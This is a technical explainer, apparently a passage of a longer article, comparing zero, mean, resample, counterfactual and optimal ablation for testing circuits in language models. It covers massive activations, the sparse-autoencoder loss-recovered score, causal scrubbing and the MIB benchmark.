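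Massive activations are nearly constant across texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the mean was −1,278 and the standard deviation was 15, about 1% of the mean's magnitude. For a median-sized activation in the 7B model, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

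| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 40% on these tests, so zeroing four numbers or fewer destroyed the models' ability to do them. The models get almost no information about the text from those numbers, although a researcher who had tried only zero ablation might have concluded that they hold vital information about it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the numbers act as biases. Later attention heads concentrate on the tokens that have massive activations and copy nearly the same thing from them each time.

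A control ablation zeroed an equal number of entries of about median size and did no harm, which rules out that zeroing any few entries would break the model. But the control changed each entry by only about 0.2, compared with up to 2,557 in the main experiment, so it can't show whether the harm there came from the role of the massive activations or from their size. Mean replacement is better evidence because it typically moved the largest entry by something like 141, hundreds of times the median, and the model's performance hardly changed.

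Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. They found that zeroing is not always harmful. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
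| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mistral-7B's perplexity of 26 million is too high for missing information to explain. The model has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 33,000. At 26 million, the model is assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

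Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the models that break from those that don't. Even Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which belong to the same family, behaved very differently. Researchers therefore can't assume that zero is safe for a new model just because it was safe for a similar one.

### Zero as the worst case in "loss recovered"

Zero ablation also has a less visible use as the bottom of a scale. Researchers often analyse a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The rewritten vector is only an approximation. To find out how much it leaves out, they put it in place of the original, run the rest of the network and measure the loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns this into a score called loss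 recovered, which is equivalent to:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) ÷ (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss, L_reconstructed is its loss with the autoencoder's approximation, and L_zero is its loss when the vector is all zeros. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

L_zero can be very large, which inflates the score. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the autoencoder raises it to 2.2. If zeroing raises the loss to 12, the score is 9.8 ÷ 10, or 98%. If the worst-case loss were 3, the same autoencoder would score 80%.

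Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using GPT-4. They argued that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even an autoencoder that explains the network's behaviour very poorly can get a high score. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, scored 98.2%. But when its output replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They proposed this compute equivalent as a more natural measure because a raw increase in loss is hard to interpret.

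Scores from different places in the network are also hard to compare. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the raw increase in loss as its main measure. The increase was consistently higher for autoencoders on the residual stream than for those on a single attention layer or MLP block. *Gemma Scope* suggests this is because the stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas one block adds only a small fraction of it. For the same reason, ablating the stream does far more damage than ablating one block, even with the mean as the baseline.

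Loss recovered can reverse this ranking. Suppose an autoencoder on one MLP block raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, and zeroing the block raises it to 2.3. This autoencoder scores 67%, while the residual-stream autoencoder in the earlier example scored 98% despite raising the loss by twice as much.

Many researchers still use zero as the worst case. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both do, and the latter applies it to the residual stream, where Gao and colleagues objected to it. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) instead use the average over a batch of inputs, which is stricter. This may still be lenient in the residual stream. When every position has the same vector, the later layers can base their predictions on little besides how common each token is overall, so the loss will be high.

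When scores bunch near the top of the scale, small differences can matter. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one set of autoencoders for the model Qwen3-8B scored 0.948 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.958 after 500 million. The unrecovered part fell by about a fifth, from 0.052 to 0.042, even though the score rose by only 0.01.

### What goes into the average

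Mean ablation avoids the worst of these problems, but the mean depends on the reference set, and so does the split between the constant and varying parts of a component's output. For example, the output of a component that responds to English text is constant if all the reference inputs are in English, but varies if half are in French.

For example, some heads in the indirect object task detect the repeated name. If a researcher averages over the test sentences, mean ablation preserves the signal that a name has been repeated, so a head that carries only that signal may seem unimportant. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over altered sentences with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserved the grammar.

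| Reference set | What the average keeps | What mean ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences, same template | Grammar, and the fact that a name is repeated | Which names appear |
| Same template with three different names | Grammar | Which names appear, and the repetition |
| General text | Whatever is common to most text | Nearly everything specific to the sentence or the task |

None of these reference sets is always the correct one. The first suits a researcher who wants to know only how the network identifies the names, and the second suits a researcher who also wants to know how it finds the repeated name.

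The mix of answers in the reference set also affects mean ablation. Suppose a component outputs +1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one. If 80% of the reference reviews are positive, the average is +0.6, and mean ablation pushes every answer towards "positive". Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* by using equal numbers of examples from each class. They were looking for the attention heads that Llama models use to classify sentiment in Indonesian, and they had no simple way to make altered versions of each natural-text input.

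Their circuit for the 1-billion-parameter model did well in both kinds of test. In a keep-only test with mean ablation, it retained 81% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 43% for an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. In a knockout test, ablating the circuit cut accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the random heads. When they repeated the tests with zero ablation, the keep-only results became more erratic, but the circuit still had the largest average knockout effect, so the knockout finding does not depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation.

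Researchers also have to choose between a separate average for each token position and a single average over all positions. A single average can badly misrepresent massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one is about −1,278 at the first token and absent everywhere else, so it contributes only about −0.3 to an average over 4,096 tokens. Replacing it with that average would be almost the same as setting it to zero, which raised the perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Owen and colleagues kept separate averages for first tokens and for all later ones because the values differ so much in scale.

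Averaging by position works best when a position has the same role in every input, for example when the tenth token of a sentence template is always the repeated name. In ordinary text the tenth token could be anything, so averaging by position mostly preserves the effects of being early or late in the text.

The number of inputs matters because a small sample gives a noisy average. If a researcher draws n reference inputs at random, independently of the test input, the expected squared size of the change is:

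(1 + 1/n) × average of ‖δ(x)‖²

When the mean is taken over a single input, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation, and the change is twice as large as with the true mean. With ten inputs it is 10% larger, and with 100 inputs 1% larger. These errors are small for one component, but a keep-only test may ablate a hundred heads at once. A small sample can also bias the mean towards particular answers, as when "Mary" appears in three of five sentences. The size of the reference set can noticeably alter a circuit's faithfulness.

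### Averages that the component never produces

A component's average output can also be a value that it never produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in a small model of Python code that is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. If the two marks are equally common and the neuron responds equally strongly to each, its average is zero, which it never outputs after either mark. The average is still a sensible replacement here because it favours neither mark.

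In other cases, the average represents a specific wrong answer. The same models have a unit that takes one value outside a list, another inside a list, and a third inside a list within a list. If these values are 0, 1 and 2, and half the reference inputs are outside any list while the other half are inside a list within a list, the average is 1. Mean ablation then gives every input the signal for being inside a single list, even when the input is outside any list or inside a nested one.

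Another problem is that the average of several vectors tends to be shorter than the vectors themselves. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 10 for each of 100 names, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. Their average has a length of only 1. When a researcher mean-ablates many such heads at once, the total in the residual stream may shrink, and layer normalisation then amplifies whatever remains. Mean ablation usually keeps the network closer to its normal operation than zero ablation does, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers receive inputs that occurred in training.

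### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used mean ablation to test some of the most detailed circuits proposed so far. They trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which should make circuits easier to trace.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. They froze every other unit at its average over the model's general training data, not just over the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar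 ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections.

This keep-only test is demanding in that averages over general training data contain little information about the task, so the circuit has to supply nearly all of it. The researchers also ran a knockout test, in which ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. However, the pruned models often gave badly calibrated probabilities. The researchers corrected this by rescaling and shifting the final logits, so the reported losses describe the circuit plus a small adjustment. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

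Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard with two requirements. First, if two values of a unit have the same meaning under a hypothesis, swapping one for the other should not affect performance. Their models met this requirement for some tasks but not all. Second, performance should also hold when any unit outside the circuit is replaced with any value it takes on the training data, not just its average. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

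They give three reasons why mean ablation is still good enough. First, an unnatural average can affect the result only if the circuit depends on the ablated units, and then it should usually hurt performance, making the circuit look worse than it is. Second, unpredictable effects should add noise without systematically making the circuit look better. Third, if mean ablation removed variation that the model needs, the knockout test should help reveal the mistake.

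The first two arguments are plausible, but they don't fully answer the concession. If a circuit works when the other units are fixed at their averages but fails when they take other ordinary values, its output still depends on those units. The evidence supports the claim that these circuits can do their tasks when the other units are fixed at their averages, but it is weaker support for the claim that everything outside the circuits is irrelevant.

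Their strongest argument for mean ablation is that replacing a unit's output with its value on a paired input can leave the circuit incomplete. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired inputs use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type, so swapping values between them preserves any information about the name, and researchers can miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Using an average over general training data removes that information. The team found that swapping values within pairs made it easier to get good scores but gave less satisfactory circuits.

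The study also shows that zero can be a natural value if a network is designed for it. The team chose a form of normalisation that gives zero a special meaning in the residual stream, and forced about three quarters of the activations to be exactly zero. A unit that outputs 0 on three quarters of tokens and 4 on the rest never outputs its mean, which is 1. Even in these models, some units mainly supply a constant. One part of the string-closing circuit, which controls which positions an attention head attends to, has almost the same value everywhere. Fixing it at a constant raised the loss on general training data by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much.

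### The case for each baseline

Zero ablation suits questions about what happens when a component is removed completely. Park and colleagues give this reason for using it to test whether certain heads that appear after training on reasoning are necessary for solving competition mathematics problems. These problems vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it was hard to find a reference set that gave a meaningful average. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five "reasoning" heads and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuit. Both ablations lowered the score on one test from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. They therefore chose zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, and they interpret a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

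This is a fair defence of the question, but a bigger difference between groups doesn't by itself justify trusting zero ablation. The groups might differ in the size of their constants rather than in what they contribute to reasoning. The results are also mixed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of 30 problems from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Zeroing heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions reduced every score to zero. Mathematical reasoning might depend on general knowledge, or those heads might supply a constant that the model needs to function. Mean ablation of the same heads could help distinguish these explanations, even with an imperfect reference set.

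Engineers who want to remove a behaviour have a practical reason to consider both zero and mean ablation. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched for connections to cut in GPT-2 small so that it would produce less toxic text. With zero ablation, cutting 12 of 11,611 connections lowered the average toxicity score on the worst prompts from 0.944 to 0.567. With mean ablation, cutting 84 connections lowered it to 0.441. The loss on ordinary web text rose slightly with zero ablation, from 4.264 to 4.280, and fell to 4.180 with mean ablation. Zeroing a connection also removes its constant part, which may be why fewer cuts were enough. But the two searches weighted toxicity reduction differently, so the comparison is not exact.

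Mean ablation is most useful for narrow tasks where researchers can say exactly what should stay fixed, such as the grammar in the indirect object task. Park and colleagues themselves think it is often preferable for such tasks.

Mean ablation misses components that do the same necessary thing on every input. When García-Carrasco and colleagues used it to prune GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, the smaller model had 100% accuracy but kept only 57% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Some of the missing heads probably contributed very little. Others may matter a good deal but have outputs that vary so little within the task that a constant can replace them.

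## Resample and counterfactual ablation

Zero and mean ablation can both set a component to a value it never outputs. To avoid this, researchers can copy the component's output from a run on another input. In resample ablation they choose that input at random, while in counterfactual ablation they choose one that differs from the original only in the detail under study. Some sources, including Heimersheim and Nanda and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), call counterfactual ablation "resample ablation".

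### Resample ablation step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to resample-ablate one attention head on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The steps are:

1. Draw another sentence at random from the reference set, such as "When Sarah and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to".
2. Run the network on that sentence and save the head's output.
3. Run the network on the original sentence, write the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers recompute.
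4. Measure performance on the original task, for example the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
5. Repeat with new draws and new original sentences, and average the results.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains the main argument for this method. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its output carries no information the task needs. They rarely mean that the network would work with any number in its place, since a huge number would break almost any network. Random draws directly test whether the task needs information from the component, because over many draws the replacement values have the same average and spread as the component's normal outputs but no connection to the current input.

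In the earlier example, a component outputs 9 when the answer is "Mary" and 11 when it is "John". Mean ablation sets the output to 10, a value the component never produces, while resample ablation sets it to 9 or 11. On a "Mary" sentence, about half the draws leave the output at 9 and the other half change it to 11, the value for "John".

### Realistic values that contradict the rest of the network

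An inserted value can be realistic on its own but inconsistent with the other components' outputs. If the ablated head's new output favours "Sarah" while the other heads still favour "Mary", the later layers receive a mixture that no real sentence would produce. Li and Janson call this spoofing. The inserted value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining information and cause activations unlike any in training. The ablation gap then includes harm from wrong information as well as from missing information.

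Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure how wrong a replacement value is. They take two inputs with opposite answers and compute:

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's output on the original input, a′ is its output on the partner, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the replacement value. At λ = 1 the component keeps its normal output. At λ = 0 its output favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 its signal is fully reversed.

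On a "Mary" sentence in the example above, mean ablation gives λ = 0, and a resampled value gives either 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives λ = 10, ten times the normal signal for the correct answer. On a "John" sentence, zero ablation gives λ = −10.

Ahmad and colleagues applied this to four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two important neurons and replaced their outputs with those from the opposite statement. This removed 53–57% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. If the margin changes in proportion to λ, neutral values would have removed about half as much, and reversing the signal caused the rest of the drop.

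Such conflicts can add up in a keep-only test, where many components have borrowed values at once. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. The labels were either ordinary words, such as "animal", or arbitrary ones, such as "foo" and "bar". The score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). With ordinary words, the proposed circuit scored 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation. With arbitrary labels, it scored no lower under resample ablation.

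Their explanation is that a randomly drawn prompt has the opposite answer half the time. This does harm only if components outside the circuit carry evidence about the answer, as they did for ordinary words. Resample ablation therefore exposed a dependence on those components that mean ablation had partly hidden.

### Choosing and repeating the draws

A single draw can be misleading. Suppose half the possible draws lower the logit difference by 4 and the other half do nothing. The average drop is 2, but any one draw would show a drop of either 4 or 0. Averaging 16 draws gives a standard error of 0.5, and averaging 100 gives 0.2. Testing hundreds of sentences with one draw each also averages out much of this noise in the estimate for the whole task, but not in the estimate for any particular sentence. The choice of test sentences adds noise too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery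 of LLMs* (2026) reports that search methods can find different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution or rephrase the old ones.

The draws also have to be random. Gao and Gao had stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and at first they took replacement values from the next prompt in the list. For prompts with ordinary words, the next prompt was often the same set of sentences with the labels exchanged, so the ablation inserted the opposite answer. For prompts with arbitrary labels, it was the same sentences with a different pair of labels in the same roles, which could only help the circuit. In one test on the model Qwen3-4B, the circuit alone seemed to beat the full network by 0.49 nats. After they corrected how they chose the replacement prompt, the circuit did worse than the full network by 0.28 nats.

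Even correct random draws can follow different rules. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took 16 draws for each autoencoder feature and compared three rules:

- Replace every value with a random one from the same feature, including zeros.
- Leave zeros alone, and replace positive values with other positive values.
- Do the same, but draw from tokens at a similar position in the text.

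On GPT-2, the 50 features ranked most important under the first rule were mostly different from those under the other two. Most autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, so the first rule can switch a feature on where it would normally be off. The other two rules prevent this, but they preserve whether the feature was active, so they test only whether its exact strength matters.

### Counterfactual ablation with a minimal pair

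In counterfactual ablation, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately, much as a clinical study might match each treated patient with a similar untreated one. A minimal pair for the indirect object task is:

- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- Altered: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

The researcher runs the network on the altered sentence, saves a head's output at each token position, and substitutes those outputs for the head's own in the run on the original sentence. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, the head's original outputs contributed to that difference.

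The two sentences have the same language, grammar, place and pair of names. In both, one name occurs twice and the next word should be a name. A head that responds only to these shared facts has nearly the same output in both runs, so exchanging its outputs changes almost nothing. The head might be essential for predicting a name at all, but this test can't detect that. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

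Researchers can change other details of the original sentence to test for other things:

| Names in the altered sentence | Answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The repeated name and its position | The two names, and the fact that one is repeated |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | The position of the repeated name | The repeated name and the answer |
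| Mary and John … Mary | John | The repeated name and the answer | The position of the repeated name |
| John and Mary … Bob | None | Whether a name is repeated | The first two names |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated | The grammar |

The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name show how much this choice matters. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), their main signal is the position of that name, in effect "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". In the third row of the table, the repeated name comes first in both the original and the altered sentence. The signal is the same, so a researcher who used this pair could conclude that the heads hardly matter. In the second row, the correct answer is "Mary" for both sentences, but the signal is different. Copying the altered sentence's signal into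 the original run would steer the network away from "Mary" and towards "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the input for exploratory work, because small changes narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Researchers can also check that a pair of prompts isolates the intended detail by making a second pair in which the wording changes but that detail stays the same. Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence in a prompt with a sentence of the opposite class, which lowered the score by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the score by only 0.08 nats, so the 2.87-nat drop was due to the change of class rather than the new wording.

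### The two directions of patching

Activation patching means copying values from one run into another. Researchers can copy altered values into the original run (often called noising) to see what breaks the behaviour, or copy original values into the altered run (denoising) to see what restores it.

The first direction tests necessity. If the network no longer ranks "Mary" above the other name when one head has its altered value, the head's original value was necessary, given that everything else stayed normal. The second direction tests whether the original value is sufficient. If restoring it in one head makes the altered run rank "Mary" above the other name, it was sufficient, given what the altered run still supplied, such as the grammar and the two names.

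The results can differ because components work together or duplicate each other. Suppose a later component depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

| The later component needs | Altered value in A alone, original run | Original value in A alone, altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Doesn't restore it |
| Either A or B | Doesn't break the behaviour | Restores it |

The name mover heads and their backups roughly fit the second row, but real backups are usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, which would leave about 30% for a necessity test to detect.

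A component can also be sufficient to restore an output when other components did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, patching altered values into the original run shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Patching original values into the altered run shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head alone doesn't help because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron works because its original value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

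A keep-only test applies the first direction to many components at once. The researcher copies altered values into everything outside the circuit. If the network still answers "Mary", the original values of those components were not necessary, so the circuit was sufficient.

### Causal scrubbing

These tests measure whether a component matters. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test claims about what a component computes. The researcher writes down what each important component is supposed to compute. If two inputs give the same result for that computation, the component's outputs on them should be interchangeable.

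Redwood Research's example is a network that receives three numbers and computes whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is correct, replacing A's output on one input with its output on the other should therefore leave the network's answer unchanged, even though the other numbers differ.

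The procedure works backwards from the network's output:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each important component, draw another input that gives the same result for the computation in the hypothesis.
3. Do the same for the earlier components that feed into it, with a separate draw for each.
4. Give the components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant their values on an unrestricted random input.
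5. Compute the final output, repeat many times, and compare the average performance with that of the normal network.

For the indirect object task, a researcher might claim that certain heads signal only the position of the repeated name. To test this with causal scrubbing, the researcher would swap those heads' outputs between any two sentences where the repeated name comes first, even if the names differ. If the heads also passed on the name itself and the network used it, performance would probably drop.

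The test is demanding because it makes every exchange the hypothesis allows in the same run, often several layers deep, so it is likely to scramble any important detail the researcher left out. Redwood Research tried it on a small network that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They scored results on a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the normal network's loss. A hypothesis about which three heads supply the important information, and what each one checks, scored 93%. Adding claims about how those heads get their information lowered the score to 72%, with up to 51 different inputs contributing to a single run.

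They also tested the usual simple explanation of induction heads, which is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This explanation scored only 35%, which showed that it was incomplete. Allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with a few other additions, raised the score to 86%. Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse circuits did not meet this standard, accept that some form of it is ultimately necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

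A hypothesis can get a high score and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, like the two harmful heads in the indirect object task. Scrambling those heads improves performance, which may hide damage elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the score most.

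The method also requires exact matches, so it doesn't suit components that track a continuous quantity. The dataset may also contain no second input with the required property.

### What a good pair requires

Counterfactual ablation usually needs two inputs whose tokens line up by position. Researchers copy a component's output position by position, so if one name is a single token and its replacement is two, every later position shifts. A head's output at "gave" might then be copied to "a". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that can generate altered inputs automatically, avoids this by replacing a word only with another single-token word of the same part of speech. It also distinguishes changes that alter the answer from those that don't, because using the wrong kind can make a circuit search meaningless.

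Many behaviours have no natural counterfactual pair. Swapping two names in a prompt is easy, but no obvious one-word change removes the need for mathematical reasoning while leaving a problem otherwise intact. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes school science questions that vary too much for a common template, so it changes only the order of the answer choices or the letters and numbers that label them. These pairs can help researchers find how a model selects the right label, but they are less likely to reveal the components that supply the scientific knowledge, because the question stays the same.

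When several pairs are possible, choosing between them is a matter of judgement and can affect the resulting circuit. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a protein sequence model, while looking for the circuit that detects repeated segments. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism found. This is reassuring, but it may not hold for other tasks, because detecting repeats is unusually well defined.

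Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found 75 circuits for a copying task in five models, using common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens generally also helped with the others. A comparison of two pairs should therefore test each circuit on both pairs, instead of only comparing lists of components.

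A paired value can also leak information about the original input. The altered sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" still contains both candidate names, so the ablation doesn't remove a head's information about who was mentioned. In the example with outputs of 9 and 11, the pairing swaps the two values, so the original answer can be recovered exactly from the replacement. The network gets the answer wrong because it processes the swapped value as usual. Li and Janson therefore classify counterfactual ablation as partial. They classify resample ablation as total because a randomly drawn value is independent of the original input.

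### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Despite these limits, Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual ablation for every circuit evaluation in the benchmark, mainly because it gives components only values they would produce on some input, unlike adding noise or inserting a constant. They also fix each input's altered partner in advance, because they think the choice of partner largely defines the task. In the indirect-object task, the partner replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, as in the "John and Mary … Bob" row above.

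The choice of partner also affects the scale of the score. The benchmark defines faithfulness as:

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

Ablating everything is the same as running the network on the altered input. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 1.78. If the altered sentence favours neither name, the logit difference with everything ablated is about 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 50%. If the altered sentence reverses the answer, that difference is about −3.56 and the same circuit's faithfulness is 75%.

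Mueller and colleagues also compared baselines for finding circuits, using a fast approximation to ablating each connection separately. They measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 100%, averaged over many circuit sizes. Searching with counterfactual values did better than searching with means in ten of eleven combinations of model and task, and tied in the other. On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, the average distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.28 with means. They note that this is expected, because the evaluation also uses counterfactual values.

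Counterfactual values had no advantage over means in a test where the correct circuit was known. The test used a model trained to solve the indirect object task with a specified circuit, and measured how well each search ranked that circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. Counterfactual values scored 0.73 and means scored 0.78. This small difference in a single artificial model doesn't show that means are better, but it does suggest that much of the advantage of counterfactual values in the main comparison came from using the same baseline for the search and the evaluation.

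## Optimal ablation and the measurement of misleading information

Baselines are hard to compare fairly when the score itself depends on a baseline. Li and Janson instead ask how well the network could perform the task, at best, without the component. They don't allow retraining, so only the component's output may change. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces that output with the constant that reduces performance the least.

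### Deletion and spoofing

An ablation can lower performance in two ways. One is deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input. The other is spoofing, the harm from a misleading replacement value.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a network that has only two possible inputs. For each input, it assigns a probability of 100% to a different answer, and it relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without this information, the network's best prediction would give each answer a probability of 50%. The KL divergence from its normal prediction would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserted the component's value from the other input, the network would assign a probability of 100% to the wrong answer, and the divergence would be infinite. Only the divergence of 0.69 measures how much the network's prediction depends on the information.

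A total ablation replaces a component's output with a value that is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify, but counterfactual ablation doesn't. Adding random noise to the output doesn't either, because part of the original signal remains.

Every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the input. If two of them give different gaps, deletion can't explain the difference, so the smaller gap is the better estimate of the harm from deletion.

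### The optimal constant

The optimal constant is:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's prediction on input X without ablation, and M_A(X, a) is its prediction when component A is set to the value a. L is a loss, usually KL divergence, and E is the average over the task's inputs.

The proof that no total ablation gives a smaller gap is short. Let g(a) be the average loss with the component fixed at a, so g(a*) is the lowest value of g. Now take any other total ablation, which may draw its replacement value A at random. Because the draw is independent of the input, the average loss over the draws that come out as a is just g(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value:

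Δ_opt = g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)] = Δ

The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, which can insert one value on "Mary" sentences and another on "John" sentences. Its gap can therefore be smaller than the gap under optimal ablation.

Li and Janson attribute the whole excess, Δ − Δ_opt, to spoofing, which makes spoofing a broad category. For example, when zeroing a massive activation ruins a model, most of the damage counts as spoofing, although the zero doesn't resemble information about any other text. The model has lost a constant it depends on, which optimal ablation can restore.

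### Two small examples

Two examples, each with a component whose value is a single number, show how the baselines can differ. In the first, the network's output equals the component's value, which is 9 or 11 with equal probability. In the second, the output is the distance between the component's value and 3, and the value is 1 or 5 with equal probability. In both, the loss is the squared difference between the ablated and unablated outputs.

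| Baseline | Gap when output = component | Gap when output = distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

In the first example, fixing the component at a gives a gap of (a − 10)² + 1. The 1 is unavoidable because a fixed value carries no information about whether the value should be 9 or 11. Zero ablation adds 100 to this. Resample ablation also spoofs, even though it inserts only values that the component really produces. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2, twice the minimum.

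Mean ablation is optimal here because the output is a linear function of the component. Li and Janson show that this holds more generally for squared error, as long as the strength of the component's effect on the output doesn't depend on the component's value.

In the second example, the component distinguishes two inputs, but the network does not use the distinction. The output is 2 either way, so deletion does no harm. Replacing the component's value with its mean, 3, changes the output to 0 and gives a gap of 4. This gap is larger than the one from zero ablation or from any other value between 1 and 5. A researcher who used only mean ablation would conclude that the network depends on information from this component, although fixing it at 1 would not change the output.

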